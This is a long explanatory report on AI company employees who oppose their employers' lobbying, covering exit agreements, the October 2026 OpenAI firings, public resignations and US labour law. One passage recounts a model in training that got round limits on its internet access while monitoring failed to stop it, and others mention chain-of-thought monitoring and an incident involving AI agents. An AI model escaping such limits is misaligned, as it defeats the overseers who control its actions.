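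That flow made the Slack warning about researchers leaving for Anthropic believable. Anthropic's greater support for regulation made it more so, because an OpenAI researcher unhappy with the company's lobbying could move to an employer closer to their views. Anthropic's researchers have less leverage over lobbying. Any rival would hire them, but they would usually be joining a company that wants less regulation than Anthropic does.

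### Belfield's two questions

The scarcity argument predates the current boom. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) credited AI workers' wins in disputes such as the one over Project Maven to a shared culture and strong bargaining power. Following earlier labour economists, he defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He also thought that companies selling to the public were easier to pressure than companies with a few large clients, which fits the ChatGPT boycott over the Pentagon deal. But few staff belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving.

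Belfield left open whether universities would train enough researchers to erode their bargaining power. By 2026 this had clearly not happened at the top of the profession. Belfield also left open whether a larger workforce would stay as united as one whose members had all attended the same small conferences. The evidence on this is mixed. Staff of rival companies signed the pacing letter together, and some researchers have formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, The Irish Times reported. But Amodei has warned colleagues that more and more people join Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, according to 凤凰网.

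Belfield also suggested that employees could act as a "veto player" on military AI, meaning that nothing would change without their agreement. Google's classified contract disproved this, at least for Google. Curi similarly claims that any deal the companies strike now will also have to satisfy their top scientists. Staff can make a deal harder for management, but management can still go ahead with it.

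### Who cannot make the threat

Policy staff know most about a company's lobbying, since they do it, but companies don't bid against each other to hire them. Fortune (2024) reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly suggested that the company was sowing division. Her departure drew attention as one of several, and there is no sign that it changed the company's lobbying. The researchers whose departure would hurt a company most tend to learn about its lobbying positions late. Dissent is therefore likely to work best when policy staff and these researchers talk to each other.

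Contractors have even less power. AI companies use both researchers with doctorates in machine learning and people doing piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and Belfield contrasted the two. Wilkins noted that OpenAI also hires its cleaners and security guards through outside suppliers, so they probably receive none of its stock.

Foreign staff with valuable skills may still find it risky to use them as leverage. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. A famous researcher could find one in a week, but a junior engineer or a policy analyst might not find one in time. The government can also put pressure on foreign staff directly. Anthropic told investors that officials who dislike its political positions might retaliate through visa decisions affecting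 its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's. If so, a company could put some of its staff at risk by taking the position they wanted.

### What could weaken the researchers' position

The most serious threat to researchers' leverage is the technology they are building. Anthropic said in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before listing its shares, that its models already contribute to its research and development. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. If that succeeds, a lab could lose many researchers without slowing down much. The few people still directing the work might become even more valuable for a while, but they would be easier to satisfy or buy off than several hundred.

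Employees who leave also normally lose money, because they give up unvested stock, which the company has promised them but they have not yet earned. Competition for researchers has made this less of a deterrent. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta have in some cases let AI researchers turn large stock awards into cash within months. In 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million each (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Such offers reduce what employees lose by leaving, but they last only while companies have money to spare. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that what they can pay depends on their cash flow, which data centres are rapidly using up.

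Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has mixed effects on employees' influence. Staff who can sell their shares can afford to resign or to criticise the company. But the listing also gives outside investors a daily share price to watch, and Anthropic has told them that disagreement over its political positions, or its failure to take one, could hurt the business. Employees other than the founders can receive a special class of share, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes as carrying votes on limited matters and no claim on profits. Thezvi found that these votes depend almost entirely on how much stock an employee has pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can't do this without the founders. The seven founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder proposals, according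 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a staff proposal on lobbying would fail without their support.

Finally, dissent can weaken as critics leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people who worked mainly on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized" there, after a wave of them had left. As Hirschman would have predicted, each departure left the remaining critics with fewer allies. OpenAI's staff were still arguing about Leading the Future two years later, but dismissals, such as the company's in October 2026, reduce the number of critics further.

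### Whether they should have this influence

The obvious objection is that the unelected staff of a few companies, most of them in one part of California, can influence laws that affect everyone, and they may choose the wrong priorities. Sarah Shoker, former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again displacing discussion of present harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

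Researchers have no mandate, but neither do executives, and the company will lobby whether or not its researchers object. The lack of a mandate is therefore a stronger argument against some kinds of dissent than others. Staff who persuade a company to drop a donation or reveal who paid for a campaign reduce its political power, which leaves legislators freer. Staff who persuade it to promote a bill are using its power for their own ends. This is fairly common. Belfield cites research showing that employee groups were largely responsible for US companies' public support for gay and transgender rights. People who welcomed that campaign should ask whether they would accept the same method from staff they disagreed with.

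Another objection is that researchers are hardly independent of the company. They own its stock, and a warning that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous may also impress investors. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies' safety warnings could help them politically and with investors before they go public, according to the Los Angeles Times. Requests that go against the company's interests are a better sign of independence. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to make such a request by opposing the company's draft federal bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part overriding state laws, but it did so after fierce criticism online, so staff may have had little to do with it.

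Some policymakers made a more practical complaint to Curi, that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Officials do need to know that a company can keep its promises. But a White House official called OpenAI an "incredible partner" in the same article, and the company's changes of position had other causes, including the Hugging Face break-in and growing political hostility to AI. Companies could also avoid some reversals by consulting researchers before they take a position.

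Employers can also enlist staff to lobby for them. In *Politics at Work*, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez found that one in four American employees had received political messages from their bosses by 2015, and that half of managers reported sending them. A renewable energy company, for example, asked workers to press Congress to renew a tax credit. Managers rated enlisting workers as effective as hiring a professional lobbyist and more effective than PAC contributions, though they were judging their own work. The practice is mostly legal, and many private companies can dismiss employees who refuse to take part. Nearly three in ten employees worried about political retaliation, and 16 percent said it had happened to someone at their workplace.

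Hertel-Fernandez argues in *Office Politics* that workers with less bargaining power are more likely to do what the boss asks, which is the scarcity argument in reverse. A leading AI researcher can ignore such a request, but a recruiter or an office manager at the same company may not feel able to. Legislators who receive a letter from AI workers should therefore find out whether executives organised it and whether anyone could safely refuse to sign.

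The best argument for listening to researchers is that they see the dangers first. The Irish Times reported that after the July break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too quickly. Belfield compares such people to the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped shape the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers are experts on what models can do and how well the safeguards work, but that does not make them better than anyone else at deciding which level of government should regulate AI or how much economic growth to give up for safety. Legislators could reasonably give great weight to researchers' evidence on risk and much less to their preferences between bills.

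*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that pressure from workers should complement formal regulation. Google employees protesting against a censored search engine for China had reached a similar view in 2018. Belfield quotes a message in which two of them wrote that staff could not be the only safeguard and called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

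Staff can also push against investors, who usually want fewer restrictions on the business. Few others inside a company are in a position to do so, and unions have far less lobbying money than businesses. Hertel-Fernandez found that US businesses spent 50 to 60 times as much on federal lobbying as unions did between 1998 and 2015. But researchers whose wealth is mostly in company shares are investors too, and they can resist pressure from other investors more easily once they have sold some.

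## What happens to AI staff who speak out or resign?

Former employees can usually criticise an AI company more freely than current ones, which is partly why a resignation is threatening. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign contracts promising never to disparage the company, and told them they could lose stock they had already earned if they refused.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

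OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The stock was often worth millions of dollars, and anyone who signed was personally liable, without limit, for later damage they did to the company's finances or reputation. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in Willison (2024), read the agreement and found that signers could not even admit that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

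The promise not to criticize OpenAI applied to criticism of any kind, so a former employee who told a reporter that the company was misleading legislators about a bill would have risked their stock just as much as one who described a safety failure.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, and he wrote about this on LessWrong. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the stock he risked at nearly $2 million. That was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the press published the terms in May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's earned stock and would remove the clause threatening to do so from its exit documents, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. OpenAI also said it had never cancelled anyone's stock, but some people had already given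 up their right to criticise the company because they believed the threat.

OpenAI dropped the exit terms more quickly than it has changed most of its lobbying positions. Nearly everyone at the company would leave one day, so the terms threatened even staff who disagreed with each other about everything else. OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping them.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In the full text, printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they asked companies not to use contracts or earned pay to stop staff criticising them over risks, and to let staff report risks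 anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has failed.

The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Staff who object to lobbying have the same problem, but the letter would not have solved it. Its requests apply to concerns about risk, so an engineer who thinks the company is funding the wrong super PAC would have to explain why that is a risk.

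Other whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The SEC bars companies from impeding reports to it. A group of senators asked OpenAI whether it banned retaliation and provided whistleblower channels, as its code of conduct required its suppliers to do (Sen. Schatz's office's *Letter to OpenAI*). AIWI thinks Kokotajlo's case influenced the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 and a proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though it says the direct link is unknown.

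### Similar terms at other companies

Anthropic had used a milder version of the same clause. When the researcher Neel Nanda left in 2022 after six months there, he accepted a cash payment in return for agreeing not to disparage the company or reveal the agreement (Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*). He had no stock to lose, and Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked. In July 2024 the company publicly gave up such clauses in severance agreements, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

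Meta has been much less willing to release people from non-disparagement agreements. The institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' organising rights, found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, later published a critical memoir. A British MP said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained to stop her disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily, but policy staff like her rarely have the bargaining power to strike such a clause from a contract. A lifelong ban on criticism in some of Google's UK contracts also lasted into October 2026.

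AI companies have also lobbied on whistleblower protections. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others opposed laws containing them, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which has whistleblower provisions. When AIWI ran a campaign in 2025 asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

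### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI no longer threatens the stock of former employees who criticise it, but it can still dismiss staff. On October 1, 2026, it announced that it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This reasoning, the paper argued, shows how a model reaches decisions. In the summer of 2026 Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. He shared a version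 of the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets.

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the examination, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

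On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

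The researchers posted an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next morning (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). The table compares their positions, drawing also on interviews and the researchers' posts.

| Allegation | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing confidential information with outsiders | All three broke clear policies, more than once, and not only in their work with evaluators | They never shared company secrets; Korbak's contacts were part of his job, and Balesni kept his managers informed |
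| Leaking to The Information | Its public statements do not accuse the three of this | They deny it, and so does Greenblatt |
| Using disappearing messages on Signal | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Leaders cited the messages as a reason, though deleting them is normal security practice |
| Opening an executive's email (Wang only) | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked to lose the access, opened one email by mistake and reported it |
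| A further breach of trust | There was a significant one, which it will not describe because it keeps employment matters private | OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled |

OpenAI has played down its two most specific complaints, about the email and about Signal, so its case for the dismissals depends mostly on conduct it has not described. In its reply, printed in Financial Express, the company referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The dismissals may have been justified if that breach was serious, but outsiders have no way to check.

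Some evidence fits the researchers' claim that the grounds were a pretext. All three had publicly criticised the industry in September. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar accusation after OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying it did so because he took security concerns to the board, as the blogger Zvi recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

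But a leak had just occurred, which explains why OpenAI was investigating. Many other employees had criticised the company openly, including those who gave money to oppose its president's super PAC, and there is no public sign that it punished them. The company's silence is also only weak evidence that its case was bad. Zvi points out that Aschenbrenner could say exactly which act got him fired, and that this made OpenAI look worse. Lawyers might have concluded that it is safer to say little.

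Balesni said on X that OpenAI had told him in a call it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. If his account is accurate, OpenAI may sincerely see what he considers safety work as a security problem. In that case, the firings would be related to criticism, but the security concern would not be a pretext for punishing it.

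The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. OpenAI said it agreed with all the recommendations and does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to shut evaluators out, and it did not. But OpenAI had promised the access before it fired them, so the letter at most made the promise harder to abandon.

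Congressman Greg Casar, who later claimed credit for Brockman's change of plan, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send it a demand for transparency. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks no law protects disclosures to private safety groups and that probably none should. No lawsuit by the three researchers has become public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving its AI agents (TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*).

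### Why critics of lobbying might take notice

The three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute about safety work with outside evaluators, and neither side has mentioned lobbying. But people who want to challenge a company's lobbying also need outsiders, such as congressional aides, campaign groups and reporters. OpenAI's reporting policy lets staff go to Congress without warning the company, but gives no such permission for talking to campaign groups. OpenAI invited METR to inspect the break-in, but it has never invited a campaign group to inspect its lobbying. An engineer who sees what happened to METR's main contact might reasonably decide not to discuss a draft bill with an advocacy group, even with a manager's informal agreement.

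Much of what the public knows about the Leading the Future dispute, including Brockman's message to staff, came from leaks. Leaking is now riskier. AIWI lists a February 2026 press report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who had seen information that later appeared in the news. The phone checks in September extended the search for leakers to private devices.

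Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang, on X, warned those still at OpenAI that they "could be next, without being told why". Both have an obvious interest in saying this, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Still, the firings probably did frighten staff, because the rules remain unclear. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Zvi thinks the answer will be an early test of the company's good faith. Such rules would help critics of lobbying only if they also covered policy work.

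Staff who avoid confidential material have less to fear. They can sign an open letter, donate to a candidate or quote a lobbying report the company has already filed without using internal documents. Apart from the leaks, these were the main methods of the employees who opposed Leading the Future.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A public resignation can reach far more people than a Slack thread. Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had joined that summer after about three years at OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About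 Dangers of AI Development*, 2026).

People had resigned from AI companies over safety before without causing anything like the reaction to Coxon's resignation. One difference was that senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent AI safe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stressed that Hubinger's statement came from the person responsible for the work and was neither a leak nor a bitter farewell. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, wrote that worry about extinction tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. A company can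 dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that is much harder when its own safety leads agree with him.

The timing also helped, because METR had just published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Coxon told the Journal had shocked him. Korbak had helped METR with that investigation, so his authorised work with outsiders contributed to the most widely noticed resignation in the industry.

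Two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, announced that week that they were leaving. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that one House Democrat wanted members to "act with urgency". Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI.

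Much of this response came from legislators who cited Coxon in support of what they already wanted. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill on an AI kill switch, a means of shutting down dangerous systems. But on NBC that Sunday, Coxon warned that such legislation would soon be obsolete and suggested letting the labs regulate themselves while Congress worked on a longer-term framework, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*. He believed that the labs' leaders really wanted to slow down. A company lobbyist could have quoted this advice against several of the bills that his resignation was helping to promote.

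Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, predicted a month later that Congress would pass none of the pending AI bills that year, and by early December it had passed none. California's legislature had already passed the two bills on AI assessors when Coxon resigned, and Newsom signed them the next day. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, referred to that week's warnings about AI in his statement, but the law carried out an earlier recommendation from the governor's expert panel (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

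The resignation's effect on the companies' own decisions is harder to judge. On September 12, four days after it, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic, its main rival, in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon probably hastened that announcement, but Anthropic had just made its own commitment, and OpenAI had already briefly given METR access after the break-in. Amodei and Altman also endorsed slowing frontier development that month, but both had said much the same in the summer.

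Coxon's resignation had a more direct bearing on lobbying in New York. The City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of AI bills, and Coxon appeared on October 5 at her request (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Kokotajlo and Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, joined remotely. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified at the same hearing, so legislators could question both the companies' policy staff and their former researchers. When asked about the three firings, OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, said that she had not been involved and that the company had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives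 and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

The bills under discussion would give whistleblowers legal protection and a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law (The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*). If the council passes them after hearing from Coxon, the case that his testimony changed a law will be stronger than the case for anything that happened in September.

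### David Robinson's resignation and others

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October, around the time the three researchers were fired. In more than three years there, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for assessing and managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches (Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*). In an essay in The Atlantic, he admitted that public resignations like his had become "something of a cliché".

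Robinson's argument was more detailed than Coxon's. OpenAI releases systems, finds problems as people use them and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach makes occasional failures almost certain, which is unacceptable if one of them could be irreversible. He described a model in training that got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and he wanted better science on controlling models before anyone built much more capable ones.

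OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators, improving its monitoring and pausing training when necessary, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. It announced no new measures in response to its former employee, who used to write its safety reports. His essay may be more useful to legislators, who can now compare the company's assurances with his judgement. OpenAI has also lost an internal critic who was directly responsible for what it told the public about risk.

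Neither man resigned over lobbying. The closest case is that of Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior OpenAI employee who left over the company's Pentagon deal in the spring (Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*).

AIWI examined what happened to six named insiders at AI and large technology companies, including Kokotajlo, and found some change at the company in every case. But AIWI chose these cases from more than 70, and well-documented cases are probably more likely to have had an effect. Three of the six later founded AI accountability organisations. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla, received about £10,000 and was still out of work. Researchers from the leading AI labs have better prospects than he did, but a policy analyst who speaks out may not.

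## Does US employment law protect staff who oppose their employer's politics?

US law protects some staff who oppose their employer's politics, but the best protection comes from state law, so it depends heavily on where they work. Legal protection matters most to policy analysts and junior engineers, who can't count on a rival lab to hire them.

### Why the First Amendment does not apply

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for what they say, but it does not bind private employers, as the law firm Shouse Law points out. Anthropic could therefore sue the Pentagon for retaliating against its speech, but an employee Anthropic fired for criticising its lobbying could not sue the company on the same ground.

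An at-will employee dismissed for criticizing their employer's politics needs a specific law to rely on. The most useful are the federal law that protects collective action by workers and, in some states, laws that protect employees' political activity.

### What section 7 covers

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". It covers workers whether or not they have a union, and almost no one at the US AI companies has one. An employer that punishes employees for exercising this right commits an "unfair labor practice".

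"Concerted" means acting with other employees or on their authority. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, also counts an employee acting alone who tries to start group action or takes a group's complaint to management, according to *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, a law journal article on workers' climate campaigns (Gaskins 2026). An engineer who asks colleagues to sign a letter is therefore acting in concert even if few reply, but one who privately tells a manager that the company is wrong about a bill probably is not.

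It is harder to show that a political campaign is for "mutual aid or protection". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Workers at a Texas paper plant wanted to hand out a union newsletter in non-working areas of the plant, outside working time. One part asked readers to write to their legislators against adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts requiring union membership, to its constitution. Another criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and urged readers to register to vote. The company blocked the newsletter because of these two parts, arguing that section 7 covered only disputes over matters an employer can control.

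The Court ruled for the workers. It reasoned that Congress knew workers often advance their interests outside the workplace, so they may appeal to legislators as long as the appeal concerns their interests as employees. The minimum-wage item qualified even though everyone at the plant already earned more than the minimum, because a higher minimum tends to raise other wages. But the justices added that some speech might be "so purely political or so remotely connected" to employees' concerns that section 7 would not protect it. They left the Board to decide which speech that was, case by case.

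Gaskins collects the cases that followed and some earlier ones. Section 7 protected engineers who wrote to Congress against easing immigration limits on foreign engineers, because the engineers feared for their jobs. It also protected ambulance workers who wore buttons opposing a ballot measure that would have kept them on call during breaks, and an employee who told a Senate committee about hazardous waste that endangered the workforce. It did not protect workers who handed out leaflets for two election candidates.

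The closest parallel to AI safety is a case in which school bus drivers wrote to a school district to oppose a contract with a new bus company. The National Labor Relations Board protected the drivers who wrote about their own pay and conditions, but not those who wrote only about the children's safety. By that reasoning, a researcher who supports an AI bill because a model might harm the public would not be protected. A researcher who supports it because it would protect AI employees from retaliation, as parts of SB 53 do, would have a much stronger claim. The same may be true of a researcher who wants to slow the automation of AI research because it threatens researchers' jobs.

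Many people would have both motives. In such cases the Board looks for the main purpose, and it has protected a newsletter about wages and safety that also quoted attacks on capitalism. Staff therefore have a legal reason to focus a letter on working conditions, even if most of them sign because they fear a catastrophe. The Court in Eastex confirmed that the Act covers workers who support another employer's staff, so Google and OpenAI employees do not lose protection just because they write a letter together.

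### Who and what it leaves out

The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, whatever their job title. A supervisor is anyone who can use independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on these matters carry weight. A research lead who decides who works on which experiment might qualify. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that the Act also does not protect "managerial" employees, who form and carry out their employer's policies. An AI company could argue that this describes its senior policy staff.

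An employee can also lose protection by attacking the company too harshly. In the Jefferson Standard case, technicians at a North Carolina broadcaster reached deadlock with it over a contract, then gave the public leaflets that ridiculed its television programmes but did not mention the dispute. The broadcaster fired them. The U.S. Supreme Court (1953) held that it had done so "for cause", calling the leaflets a "sharp, public, disparaging attack" on the company's product and business policies.

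The Board now asks whether a public statement relates to a labour dispute and, if so, whether it is too disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue to protect. Gaskins explains that federal appeals courts approach the second question differently. The Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest, looks at whether the workers unjustifiably disparaged the product. The D.C. Circuit gives weight to whether they meant to win support or to do harm. The difference matters for AI staff because a letter supporting a safety bill usually implies that the signers' own product is dangerous. A company can appeal against a Board order in any circuit where it does business, so a San Francisco employee can't assume that a sympathetic court will hear the case.

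Stopping work is riskier than writing a letter. The Eastex opinion suggested that workers might have less right to put economic pressure on an employer over something it does not control. The Board's chief prosecutor, the General Counsel, took that view in 2006 about a strike over immigration law, but a successor took the opposite view in a 2017 memo. The memo relied on a case in which taxi drivers struck over a state agency's decision to allow more cabs. The Board had found that their employer had enough control because it could have lobbied the agency. An AI company already lobbying on a bill could hardly deny such influence, so its staff might have a better argument than most political strikers, though no court has settled the point.

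### Section 7 in 2026

Recent rulings have made the right to political expression at work less secure. In 2024 the Board held that Home Depot had broken the law by dismissing an employee who refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. An appeals court threw out that decision in November 2025 and sent the case back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025). The judges assumed, without deciding, that the slogan counted as section 7 activity, then asked whether the shop had special reasons to ban it, such as protecting its public image (the law firm Wiley's *Eighth Circuit Upholds Businesses’ Discretion to Control Their Own Brands*). The ruling is a weak guide to arguments among AI staff on Slack, because customers don't see those as they would an apron.

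The Board needs three members to decide cases. It fell short for about a year after President Trump removed member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, and had three again on January 7, 2026. Since August it has had three Republicans and one Democrat, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). By tradition the Board overturns its precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have.

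The General Counsel, Crystal Carey, has told them which precedents she wants to challenge. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, listed several that help dissenters:

- *Miller Plastic* takes a broad view of when one worker's complaint counts as concerted.
- *Lion Elastomers* gives workers some latitude for heated conduct while they exercise their rights.
- *Stericycle* makes a workplace rule presumptively illegal if it tends to discourage workers from using section 7.
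- *McLaren Macomb* makes it illegal even to offer a severance agreement that broadly waives these rights, which would cover some of the non-disparagement terms AI companies have used.

Her regional offices must apply these rulings until the Board replaces them, which could happen soon. Jackson Lewis' *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026) calculates that the majority has about 13 months, because its chairman's term ends in December 2027 and a Democratic Senate is unlikely to confirm a successor. The Board would then have exactly three members. The president can now dismiss any of them, because the Supreme Court ended their protection from removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a single dismissal could shut the Board down again (Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026)).

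A worker can't bypass the Board by suing. The worker files a charge with a regional office, and the General Counsel's staff decide whether to prosecute. No court can review a decision not to prosecute. If they prosecute and win, the Board can order the company to rehire the worker and make up lost pay, but it can't impose punitive damages. Reinstatement may be worth a lot to a researcher with millions of dollars in stock, but most would have found another job by the time it came.

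### California's law on political activity

California's protection is broader because it also covers political activity unrelated to working conditions. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt or enforce rules or policies that prevent employees from taking part in politics or tend to control their political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them follow, or refrain from, any course of political action. An AI company that told engineers to stop supporting a safety bill or lose their jobs would be doing almost exactly what section 1102 forbids.

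These provisions date from 1915, and the courts have read "political activity" broadly. In 1979 the California Supreme Court ruled that it covered campaigning for gay rights as well as work for a party. The court said the term involves espousing a cause and "some degree of action to promote the acceptance thereof by other persons" (quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics*). Van de Kamp and Kempsky (1986) added in *Opinion No. 85-404*, written for the state attorney general, that an employer can break the law without dismissing anyone, because any loss of status or benefits is enough. Supporting or opposing an AI bill seems well within the court's definition.

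Firing one person for a particular political view may in effect announce that the company will not tolerate that view, and such an announcement counts as a "rule, regulation, or policy". A state appeal court reasoned this way in *Nava v. Safeway* (2013), in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The employee still has to show a political motive. A company that restricts all political talk equally has a better defence than one that restricts only its critics.

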